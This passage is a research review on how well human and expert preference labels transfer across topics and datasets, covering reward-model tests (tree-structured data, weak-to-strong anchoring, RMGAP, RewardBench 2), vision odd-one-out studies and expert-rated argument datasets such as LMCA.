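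The theory favors trees under one set of conditions. The possible responses must be very diverse, and the similarity edges must stay noisy however much data there is. To measure diversity, Qiu and colleagues divide the responses into $M$ clusters and ask how close together the members of a cluster can be. In the most diverse settings, the average distance within a cluster shrinks in proportion to $M^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The upper limit on average uncertainty is then lower for trees than for chains by a factor of

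$$\frac{(\log n)^{1-\alpha}}{\log \log n}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The stated improvement of "up to Θ(log n/log log n)" corresponds to $\alpha$ near zero. With 20,000 comparisons, and ignoring constants that the theory doesn't supply, the factor would be about 4.3 for $\alpha$ near 0 and 1.4 for $\alpha = 0.5$. For $\alpha = 0.9$ it would be about 0.5, which favors chains, and trees would pull ahead only in datasets too large to exist. If the similarity edges become very reliable, chains have the better limit in these diverse settings. In less diverse settings, the two limits shrink at the same rate.

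The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that a fully trained reward model behaves like an ideal reasoner on the network, that only the best path between two responses counts, that the noise on each edge follows a logistic distribution, and that possible responses far outnumber comparisons. The theory also compares upper limits on uncertainty, and a smaller limit doesn't guarantee less uncertainty. The analysis covers a single prompt, and Qiu and colleagues say that it extends easily to many. But people normally compare responses to the same message, so any path from chest pain to medicines would have to go through responses that the language model treats as similar.

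The experiments offer more practical support for trees. Qiu and colleagues built tree-shaped and chain-shaped datasets of about 20,000 pairs each for conversation, dialogue summaries and school mathematics. They trained reward models on these datasets, then used the reward models to train assistants based on older models with 7 billion parameters. The tree-trained assistants beat the chain-trained ones in 74% of comparisons in conversation, 63% in mathematics and 58% in summaries, an average of 65%. On the mathematics test, the tree-trained assistant got 51% of final answers right, compared with 43% for the chain-trained assistant and 36% before either kind of training. Labelling the trees also took less work, because their responses were about 21% shorter on average, excluding the shared openings, though nearly all of the saving came from conversation and mathematics.

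GPT-4 gave all the preference labels and also judged the head-to-head comparisons, so the win rates partly measure how well each assistant learned GPT-4's preferences. The mathematics scores are better evidence because the problems have known answers. None of the tests measured the reward models' accuracy on unfamiliar topics.

Some of the gains might have a simpler explanation than the network theory. Two responses with the same opening differ in fewer ways, so there are fewer possible explanations for the label. Developers could get the same benefit by asking doctors to compare answers matched for length and for whether they mention hospitals. They would need to be careful, because Pukdee and colleagues warn about pairs made by editing.

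### Broad and narrow judgments of images

The studies so far change which comparisons a model learns from, but not how wide a range of subjects each comparison spans. Vision research comes closer to doing so. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) argues that image models capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones. For example, dogs and fish are both animals, but they look so different that a model may represent them very differently. One standard image classifier represented lizards much like some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colors or backgrounds.

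To measure this, the researchers collected a dataset called Levels by showing people three photographs and asking which was the odd one out. In coarse-grained trials, the photographs came from three different categories. In fine-grained trials, all three came from one category, and in class-boundary trials, two came from one category and the third from another. The final dataset covers 473 people, who each had 330 trials, and five people saw each set of three. The median response took 2.0 seconds for class-boundary sets, 3.1 for fine-grained sets and 3.3 for coarse-grained sets. People also agreed with each other least on the coarse-grained sets.

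Muttenthaler and colleagues used Levels only for testing. They trained on human judgments from an older dataset, THINGS, in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about photographs of 1,854 objects. The sets of three photographs were random, so nearly all the comparisons were coarse-grained. The researchers adjusted a large image model, the teacher, to reproduce these choices and how uncertain people were about them. They then used the teacher to judge 10 million sets of ordinary photographs and trained seven other models to match its judgments.

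Muttenthaler and colleagues also repeated the procedure with a teacher that was not trained on the human choices. Subtracting those results separates the effect of the human labels from the effect of copying a strong model. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Type of set | Agreement among people | Models before training | Models after training | Average gain from the human labels |
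|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 61.9% | 35–57% | 66–69% | 12.7 points |
| Fine-grained | 65.9% | 41–63% | 59–63% | 3.1 points |
| Class-boundary | 89.2% | 70–94% | 93–94% | 2.3 points |

Models can score above the agreement figure because the test compares them with the majority choice, while individual people often choose differently. The human labels helped most at the level where people had given them, and a little at the others. The researchers were surprised by the fine-grained gain and suggest that it came from combining broad human judgments with detail already in the teacher model. On a separate set of similarity ratings within single categories, the models improved for animals and cars but not clearly for fruit, furniture or vegetables, perhaps because THINGS contains more animals and cars.

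The trained models also generalized better on other tasks. With one labelled example per class, they classified images more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also improved on tests where the subgroups change, such as learning "dog" from Dalmatians and then recognizing poodles. This resembles transfer to a new subtopic. On photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. However, copying the teacher without human labels produced most of the one-example gains. The human labels added a small improvement in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset.

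A model trained directly on the 4.7 million human choices overfitted to the 1,854 photographs, and its one-example accuracy on a standard test almost always fell below where it had started. The labels became useful once the teacher model had extended them to a much larger and more varied set of images. Comparing random sets of three images worked consistently worse than comparing sets with two similar images and one different one.

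Part of this probably carries over to language, because in both fields labels act on a representation that many cases share, so a broad judgment can affect narrow ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues expect, but did not test, that language models have similar weaknesses in their broad structure, because the models are mostly trained to choose between close alternatives. A developer could also copy the method by training a judge on a few expert labels and using it to label many different cases, although the judge's mistakes would spread to the new labels too.

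The case for giving doctors broad questions is much weaker. Even the coarse-grained judgments in the vision study were each about three particular photographs, so none of them resembles a principle for a whole field. The nearest medical equivalent is showing a doctor three messages, one about chest pain, one about a rash and one about two medicines, and asking which two call for the same kind of response. Her answer would show which cases she considers alike, but not what the assistant should say in any of them. Because Muttenthaler and colleagues never trained models on the same number of fine-grained human judgments, their results can't show that broad comparisons are a better use of people's time. They also had millions of judgments that anyone with good eyesight could make in a few seconds, whereas a team of doctors might supply a few hundred.

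## Tests of reward models on unfamiliar domains and datasets

A few hundred verdicts from doctors would be much more useful if a model could apply them to messages unlike the ones the doctors saw. Researchers have tested this with changes of different sizes. The smallest is a new answer to a familiar question, and the largest is a whole dataset that other people collected for other purposes. Accuracy usually falls as the change gets larger, but the cause of the drop also becomes harder to identify.

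### New answers and new questions

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on questions with known answers. One dataset had 40,000 Olympiad-style maths problems, and the other had 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology. Each training pair contained a correct and an incorrect response from the same language model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing a better model's style. Some judges learned to copy explanations that led to the right verdict, some learned to prefer these over explanations that led to the wrong one, and some did both. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct response whichever came first, so random guessing would score 25%.

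The researchers then tested the judges on new responses, half to questions from the training set and half to questions they had left out. On maths, accuracy was lower for the unseen questions in 17 of 18 combinations of judge, training method and response source. The average difference was 4.9 percentage points and the largest was 10.2. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy was lower for the unseen questions in all 12 comparisons, by 1.2 to 4.5 points.

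These losses look smaller compared with the gains from training. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the same judges' maths scores before training. The table shows the judges trained in both ways on stronger models' responses.

| Judge | Seen questions, before training | Seen questions, after | Unseen questions, before training | Unseen questions, after |
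|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4% | 65.2% | 27.8% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 28.7% | 67.3% | 29.1% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 37.7% | 81.3% | 38.0% | 71.1% |

Before training, the judges did about equally well on both sets of questions, so the unseen ones weren't harder. Training raised the largest judge's accuracy by 43.6 points on seen questions and 33.1 points on unseen ones, so about three-quarters of the gain transferred. At least 60% of the gain transferred in each of the 18 maths combinations, although Singh and colleagues conclude that judges struggle with new questions.

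Some of that benefit probably had little to do with maths. An untrained judge loses a point whenever its verdict changes with the order of the responses, and training may have made such changes less common. A judge also had an unusual advantage on the seen questions, because the answer to a maths problem is easier to memorize than a doctor's verdict on a chest-pain message.

Judges can score lower on new responses even when the questions stay the same. Singh and colleagues divided the models that wrote the responses into a weak group, which solved 17 to 26% of the maths problems, and a strong group, which solved 42 to 50%. Judges trained on weak responses scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on strong ones. But untrained judges also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong responses, so part of the drop came from harder pairs. In a fairer comparison, which tested all judges on strong responses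 and changed only the training data, judges trained on strong responses scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than those trained on weak ones. A short round of extra training on strong responses closed about half of this gap for Llama, and little or none of it for the other two models. A medical team would probably need some fresh labels whenever its assistant started to answer differently, even if patients kept asking the same things.

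### From one preference dataset to another

GENIES, a benchmark that Joshua Clymer and colleagues published in 2023, was an early test of reward models on data that differed more from their training data. They built 69 shifts between training and test data and kept the 15 hardest. The reward models tended to favor responses that resembled internet text, and did not reliably learn to favor ones that followed instructions. Methods that used the models' internal representations generalized better than ordinary training, but they also often failed. The models are now very old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

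Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied the question using six existing preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Lengths in the table are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Average prompt | Average preferred response | Preferred response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | People choosing between two responses | 162 | 56 | 59% |
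| HelpSteer3 | Graded preferences from several people | 565 | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 ratings of several qualities | 182 | 275 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | People choosing between two responses | 149 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Preferences for the safer response | 61 | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | Several criteria for responsible AI | 137 | 47 | 34% |

Le and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model supervises a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small teacher learned from the original labels on half of a dataset's training pairs, then labelled the other half, and a larger student learned only from the teacher's labels. They tested the student on held-out pairs from that dataset and, without further training, on the other two datasets in the same category.

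They compared student and teacher with three measures. Let $A_m(S,E)$ be the pairwise accuracy of a student whose labels come from source dataset $S$ when the test is dataset $E$, and let $A_w(S,E)$ be the teacher's. For a target dataset $T$ that neither model trained on:

$$\text{Weak-to-Strong Raw Gain} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)$$

$$\text{Absolute OOD Gain} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

$$\text{Net Transfer Score} = \text{Absolute OOD Gain} - \max\big(0,\; A_w(S,S) - A_m(S,S)\big)$$

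"OOD" stands for out of distribution. The raw gain is the student's improvement over its teacher on the source dataset, and the absolute gain is its improvement over the teacher on the target. The net score subtracts a penalty if the student became worse than the teacher on the source.

One student, built on Qwen3-8B and trained on HelpSteer3, got opposite results on two targets. The training method encouraged confident predictions so that the student would copy fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

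| Test dataset | Teacher | Student | Difference | Net Transfer Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (source) | 75.7% | 73.4% | −2.3 | – |
| UltraFeedback | 67.4% | 71.8% | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 59.4% | 57.9% | −1.6 | −3.9 |

The student model was only 58% accurate on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would be 50% accurate. A developer who tested it only on UltraFeedback would have thought that it had learned something general about helpfulness.

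These measures don't show how much the labels contributed. Both the teacher and the student learned from HelpSteer3, so a positive gain may mean only that the larger model is more capable.

The models that Le and colleagues trained directly on the original labels, as a ceiling for comparison, are more informative about human feedback. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on helpfulness:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
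|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 18.4 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on HelpSteer3. A model trained on Anthropic Helpful gets 72.6% there, so 6.7 points of the drop reflect a harder test. The remaining 11.7 points come from training on a different dataset. This training gap averages 5.2 points over both model families and all 24 combinations of source and target. It is about 8.4 points for the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 for the harmlessness ones.

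The harmlessness results also show that raw accuracy can be misleading, since similarity to the training data doesn't fully predict it. A Llama model trained on RAIL scores 91.1% on RAIL but 96.5% on the unfamiliar PKU-SafeRLHF, where the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scores 89.3%. The Qwen models show the same pattern. Perhaps the training labels in PKU-SafeRLHF are noisier than the test labels, or perhaps training on RAIL happens to teach a distinction that helps on the PKU test.

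### Anchoring the representations

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset pulls a model's hidden representations towards features that matter only there. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training and penalizes the student for moving away from it. For each response, the training penalty becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{Td} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{frozen}} \rVert^2$$

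where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $d$ is the number of values in each representation, and $h_t$ and $h_t^{\text{frozen}}$ are the two models' final-layer representations of token $t$. (The preference term covers a whole pair, and the second term applies to both of its responses.) A larger $\lambda$ holds the student closer to the original. The frozen copy adds about 14% to training time and plays no part once training ends.

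Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other weak-to-strong methods. For example, when Llama learned from HelpSteer3, anchoring raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. Light anchoring worked better than heavy anchoring, so the student needed to change its representations somewhat. Simpler ways of limiting change, such as stopping training early, gave part of the benefit. Penalizing changes to the weights instead of the representations worked better on UltraFeedback but worse on Anthropic Helpful.

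Anchoring didn't always help. When Llama was trained on Anthropic Helpful, anchoring lowered its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 68.9% to 66.3%. The hardest case was Qwen moving from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, where the anchored student scored 56.8% and its much smaller teacher scored 59.4%. Heavier anchoring lowered the student's score to 54.3%, and anchoring the middle layers gave 55.4%. Even the large model trained on the original labels scored only 58.4%, so the teacher's mistakes can't be the only cause.

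On an unfamiliar dataset, an ordinary student was on average 6.4 points less accurate than a large model trained on that dataset's own labels. Anchoring reduced the gap to 5.5 points, but even a large model trained on the source dataset's original labels was 5.2 points behind. Anchoring therefore seems to have recovered most of the accuracy the student lost by learning from a weak teacher, but little of what it lost by learning from a different dataset. The experiments used anchoring only with a teacher's labels, so it is unknown whether it helps with labels that come straight from doctors.

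### Different preferences for the same request

A reward model can also fail on familiar subjects if people want something other than what its training data favored. For example, a nurse and a frightened parent may both ask about a child's fever, and the best answer for one could be a poor answer for the other.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to the request. It starts with 1,097 requests about chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Language models wrote four responses to each, which differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then saw all four and, for each one, rewrote the request to make that response the best choice. In one example about armed robbery, a short, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one goes with a request to explain the term at a safety workshop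 for teenagers. Each rewritten request also has two paraphrases.

Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3-8B, was the most accurate of 24 reward models and judges in pairwise comparisons, at 70.0%. It picked the best of the four responses 49.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its full ranking of the responses stayed the same across all three phrasings in 58% of cases. A much larger language model that ranked the four responses directly was about as accurate but kept the same ranking in only 16% of cases.

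Skywork's pairwise accuracy was about 73% for chat and safety, 68% for writing and 66% for reasoning. Zhou and Li checked that the maths and code responses were correct and varied only their style, so the reasoning result isn't evidence of weak mathematics. They suggest that worked solutions leave less room for variation in style, which would make the differences harder to detect.

These results suggest that reward models trained on many individual judgments learn fairly fixed preferences. A model that learned to prefer thorough answers may still give them high scores when the user has asked for something brief. However, language models wrote both the requests and the responses, and people inspected only a fifth of the items. Human accuracy on the same pairs would be a useful comparison, since some of the intended matches may not be obvious to people either.

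### Differences between domains

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models across six domains with 1,865 prompts. In five of the domains, the model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, called ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

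| Evaluator | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Ties | Maths | Precise instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | 96.8 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 76.5 |

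The evaluators date from 2025, and today's best models would probably score higher, but how unevenly one reward model can perform matters more here. Skywork scored 32 points higher on focus (staying on the user's request) than on precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

Malik and colleagues built the domains differently, so the gap doesn't mean that preference labels transfer to one domain and not to the other. For focus, a language model slightly rewrote the prompt to produce responses that were off topic or otherwise unsuitable. For precise instructions, a program checked whether each response met the added condition. For factuality, two language models had to agree on which responses were accurate. The gap may exist because off-topic responses are easier to spot.

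Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which helps separate the effects of the preference data from those of the base model. The preference data behind the Skywork models helped most with focus and safety, while the Tulu data helped more with factuality. Combining the two gave the best average score for every base model. In maths, the base model mattered far more than the labels. Reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat ones built on Llama models ten times as large, because the Qwen model was already good at maths.

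Across 113 reward models, the average score had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the models picked the best of 16 responses on other tests. The average was much less useful for predicting results in reinforcement learning. Performance there dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the assistant, or when its training prompts differed from the ones used in reinforcement learning. Rankings can also change with the kind of test. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored higher than the Qwen3-8B version on this benchmark, 84.1 to 78.4, but Zhou and Li found the Llama version slightly worse at following varied preferences.

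### Separating topic from dataset

A reward model may do worse on a new dataset for reasons other than a change of topic. Preference datasets differ in almost everything else too, including who gave the labels, what instructions they followed, which models wrote the responses and how people phrased their requests. HelpSteer3's prompts are three and a half times as long as Anthropic Helpful's, and its preferred responses are about seven times as long. Neither dataset is about a single subject, so topic may even be one of the smaller differences between them. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these factors or show that changes in the representations alone cause the failures.

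Some explanations can be checked, such as a preference for longer responses. Ignoring ties in length, a rule that always picks the longer response would be right 59% of the time on Anthropic Helpful and 34% on RAIL, a 25-point drop without any change in medical, legal or other knowledge. Within helpfulness, though, the same rule would score between 56% and 59% on all three datasets, so a simple preference for length can't explain the large gaps there. Low connectivity between the training comparisons and the test might explain some of those gaps, but any of the differences could cause low connectivity.

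A controlled test would vary the topic and the method of collection separately. Suppose one team of doctors labels pairs about medicines and several other health topics, using the same instructions and responses from the same assistants. A second team labels the same range of topics under its own instructions, with responses from other assistants. The researchers train four copies of one reward model on equal numbers of labels and test them all on the first team's held-out medicine pairs. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

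| Training labels | First team's labels | Second team's labels |
|---|---|---|
| About medicines | 80% | 71% |
| About other health topics | 76% | 68% |

The full table shows that changing the topic lowers the score by 3 or 4 points and changing the collection lowers it by 8 or 9. Someone who compared only the 80% with the 68% would attribute the whole 12-point drop to the new topic. If the same model scored 65% before training on any labels, the first team's labels about other topics still raised its score on medicines by 11 points.

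The researchers would need to repeat this, holding out each topic in turn, because medicines might be unusually easy or hard. They would also need many test pairs. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a test of that size could easily miss a 4-point topic effect. Matching response lengths across topics would rule out length as an explanation.

Of the studies here, Singh and colleagues' comparison of seen and unseen questions comes closest to a controlled test of transfer. It keeps the response-writing models and the labelling method fixed, and the untrained judges' results show that the two sets of questions are about equally hard. But it changes only the question, and its labels come from answer keys instead of human preferences. Researchers could run a longer test on the same multiple-choice collection by leaving out all the law questions,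 training on the other 13 fields, and repeating this for each field. That would still only test how judgments of correctness transfer, and a doctor's preferences may transfer differently. Research on argument quality gets closer to expert preferences, with models that predict human ratings of arguments on topics left out of training.

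## Expert ratings of arguments and their transfer across topics

Nobody can check a verdict on an argument about free will, or about what a test result implies for the safety of a future AI system, against an outcome. With medical advice, developers can eventually compare doctors' verdicts with what happens to patients. Few people can judge arguments about free will or future AI safety well, and they need several minutes for each one.

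Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that human judgment is systematically flawed on some "fuzzy tasks", which are tasks without clear evaluation criteria. People's approval doesn't show that an answer to such a task is correct, so training directly on it isn't enough. One alternative is to train on tasks that people can judge more reliably and rely on transfer to the rest. Judging a single argument might be one of these more reliable tasks, but ratings of arguments would be much more useful if ratings on some topics also made a judge more accurate on others.

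### Good critiques in student essays

In *Detecting Good Arguments in a Non-Topic-Specific Way*, Beigman Klebanov, Gyawali and Song (2017) of the Educational Testing Service asked whether a single model could recognize good arguments on any topic. Such a model would be useful in large-scale essay scoring, where new questions often come into use before anyone has rebuilt the scoring system.

Students read a short argument and wrote an essay criticizing it, and annotators marked which sentences contained a good critique. One argument was that a new policy had caused a 10% fall in unemployment over four years. A student replied that unemployed people might have died in that time, which didn't count as a good critique because so many deaths would be extremely unlikely. Complaints such as "The author should provide more information" were too vague to count.

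For the same-topic test, the researchers trained a separate model for each of three arguments, with 260 essays for training and 40 for testing. For the new-topic test, they used 50 essays on each of ten other arguments. They trained on nine arguments and tested on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested on each argument once.

| What the model used | Accuracy, same topic | Accuracy, new topic |
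|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always guessing the more common label) | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| Words and short phrases | 73.8% | 64.5% |
| The role of each sentence and its neighbors in the essay | 67.7% | 68.7% |
| Both, with words from the original argument generalized | 74.5% | 70.6% |

The roles were categories such as thesis, main point, support and conclusion. The researchers generalized the words by replacing any content word that also appeared in the original argument with its part of speech, so "should not build" would become "should not" plus a verb. With both changes, the gap between the two tests fell from about 9 points to 4.

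However, that gap is a poor measure of how much a change of topic hurts performance, because the two tests used different essays and guessing was right 8 points more often in the same-topic test. The best model beat guessing by 8.5 points on a familiar topic and by 12.6 points on a new one.

The features that transferred had more to do with how students write than with whether the students are right. Sentences containing "I", "evidence" or "argument" usually lacked a specific critique, while "might", "perhaps" and "not" were signs of a good one. A student who learned this could raise their score without improving their argument.

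### Different sources and standards

*Cross-Domain Argument Quality Estimation* (Fromm, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer between four datasets of short arguments that people had rated by different standards. For UKPConv, people chose the more convincing of two arguments. The SwanRank ratings measured how easily a reader could interpret an argument. For the two IBM datasets, people said whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument in a speech, whatever their own opinion.

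The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the ratings. Within each dataset, they kept the training and test topics separate, counting arguments for and against a proposal as one topic. The table shows the correlation between predicted and human ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| Trained on | UKPConv | SwanRank | IBM-ArgQ | IBM-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
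| UKPConv (1,052 arguments from debate websites) | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| SwanRank (5,375 from a debate website) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| IBM-ArgQ (5,300 that people wrote on request) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| IBM-Rank (30,497 that people wrote on request) | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| The three datasets other than the test dataset | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The source of the arguments seems to have mattered more than the standard for rating them. A model trained on UKPConv did nearly as well on SwanRank as SwanRank's own model, although the two datasets' ratings measured different things. On IBM-Rank, the models trained on debate websites were almost useless. Training one model on three datasets together mostly fixed this, and on every test the combined model roughly matched or beat the model trained only on that test's dataset. Fromm and colleagues conclude that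 the standards don't contradict each other and recommend combining all available data.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to pool labels from different teams, but the IBM results are the easiest case, because the two datasets used the same question and the same kind of source and may share some topics. The correlations are also low, partly because people disagree about argument quality. Beigman Klebanov and colleagues report that agreement in the SwanRank study was only about 0.40, where 1 is perfect.

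### Recognizing the subject instead of the argument

A model can also score well by learning which subjects tend to carry a certain label. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, studied this on the simpler task of deciding whether a sentence is an argument. They took 1,700 sentences, half of them arguments, from each of 17 datasets and trained four small BERT-like models. They measured performance with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives arguments and non-arguments equal weight. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

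When models trained on one dataset were tested on another, 62% of the scores were below 0.65 and 8% were below 0.5. Training on 16 datasets and testing on the seventeenth worked better. With this training, the strongest of the four models averaged 0.66, but the best scores from models trained and tested on the same dataset averaged 0.80.

Feger and colleagues then removed punctuation and words such as "the", "because" and "therefore", which eliminated about half of each sentence. One argument became "increase routes people transport easily". In 16 of the 17 datasets, the best score fell by only about 0.05 on average, although a model that recognizes arguments by their reasoning should do much worse on such text. The words about the subject were therefore nearly enough by themselves to identify arguments.

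In the remaining dataset, a sentence counted as an argument if it contained one of five markers, such as "so", "if" or "but". Models reached 0.96 on the full sentences and at most 0.59 without the markers. They had learned the labelling rule almost perfectly, but this rule helped them little on other datasets.

These models are tiny by current standards, so their failures are weak evidence about what a modern judge can do. The problem with the tests still applies, because a strong judge can also learn which subjects or styles tend to get high ratings.

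### A dataset of rated critiques

The most detailed recent set of expert labels on arguments is Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built it for what they call conceptual questions, which have no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by considering arguments. The topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety.

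Each item pairs a position, a short text defending some view, with a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 in seven fields. One position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is", meaning a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

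One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another is that the second premise does, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. The table shows the average of three experts' ratings, along with the ratings Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the first critique.

| Field | What it measures | Objection to first premise | Same objection, Claude Opus 4 | Objection to second premise |
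|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0.03 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | The share of the critique that is true | 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what it means | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Dead weight | The share that adds nothing to the critique | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
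| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

Centrality and strength have numerical definitions. Suppose someone's position is that X and Y are independent, each is 50% likely, and either would make Z true. Z is then 75% likely. Refuting X would lower that to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only half succeeds, its strength is 0.5, and it refutes about a sixth of the position (1/3 × 0.5). Raters often couldn't tell whether a critique was strong against a minor claim or weak against a major one, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the products.

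Each rating is a label on a single case, while the rubric that defines the fields covers every topic.

Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the first version. The researchers generated a large number, had their best AI judges rate them, and kept some on which the judges disagreed, a form of active learning, and some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. They made the final selection by hand. This gave the experts harder cases to rate, but the dataset is therefore not a random sample of critiques.

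The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could do well just by noticing such differences in style.

### Are arguments easier to judge than conclusions?

LMCA is based on the idea that people can judge an argument about a philosophical question more reliably than they can judge the answer, especially if they see the argument in context. For example, judging whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory is much harder than recognizing that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant if the utilitarian has limited the theory to finite cases.

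The example about Aunt Dahlia supports the thesis. The first objection fails because describing a moral belief isn't making a moral claim. An anthropologist could report Aunt Dahlia's belief without thinking Bertie ought to do anything. But anyone who accepts the second premise has to accept all of her moral beliefs. A rater can work this out and still be unsure whether some better argument could get from an "is" to an "ought".

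This is a favorable case, however, because judging the argument depends almost entirely on logic. Another position in the dataset is that poverty doesn't make people less free, since only active interference by others can do that. The critique of it compares a person born without legs to a person whose government removed their legs at birth. The objection is that it would be strange to call only the second person unfree to walk. Four experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. How convincing the comparison seems depends a good deal on what the rater already thinks freedom is, so raters are partly judging the conclusion when they judge the argument.

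Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found that differing interpretations of a text caused far more disagreement. They also report that raters who held opposite views on whether one critique's conclusion was correct closely agreed on how strong the critique was. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is only one case. A full test would have the same people rate both conclusions and arguments, then compare how much they disagreed about each.

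Even reliable ratings of individual arguments wouldn't settle what to conclude from the arguments together. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people can combine individually sound pieces of evidence badly, particularly when the pieces share assumptions. For example, five good critiques that all depend on the same doubtful intuition are much weaker evidence than five independent ones.

### What the ratings cost and how far raters agree

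Rating a short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes on average, while each judgment about photographs in the vision study took two or three seconds. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMCA had 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. At 5 to 15 minutes each, the ratings would have taken roughly 180 to 535 hours, and more if many of the texts were long. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the critiques, so a judge trained on LMCA mostly learns one person's view of what makes a critique good.

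To find out how much that matters, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their differences in writing and in 7 to 8 hours of meetings. If four to six people attended throughout, the meetings alone took about half an hour to an hour of expert time per critique.

The researchers measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences across the rating fields. Before the discussion, the raters differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and afterwards by 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5, the best judge at the time, differed by 0.17. The experts' differences are somewhat understated because their own ratings were part of the average. A fairer comparison uses 209 critiques that Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by 0.208.

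Rechecking one's own ratings helped nearly as much as the meetings. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and the distance between her ratings and the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the AI judges' ratings while rechecking, but she felt they contributed relatively little.

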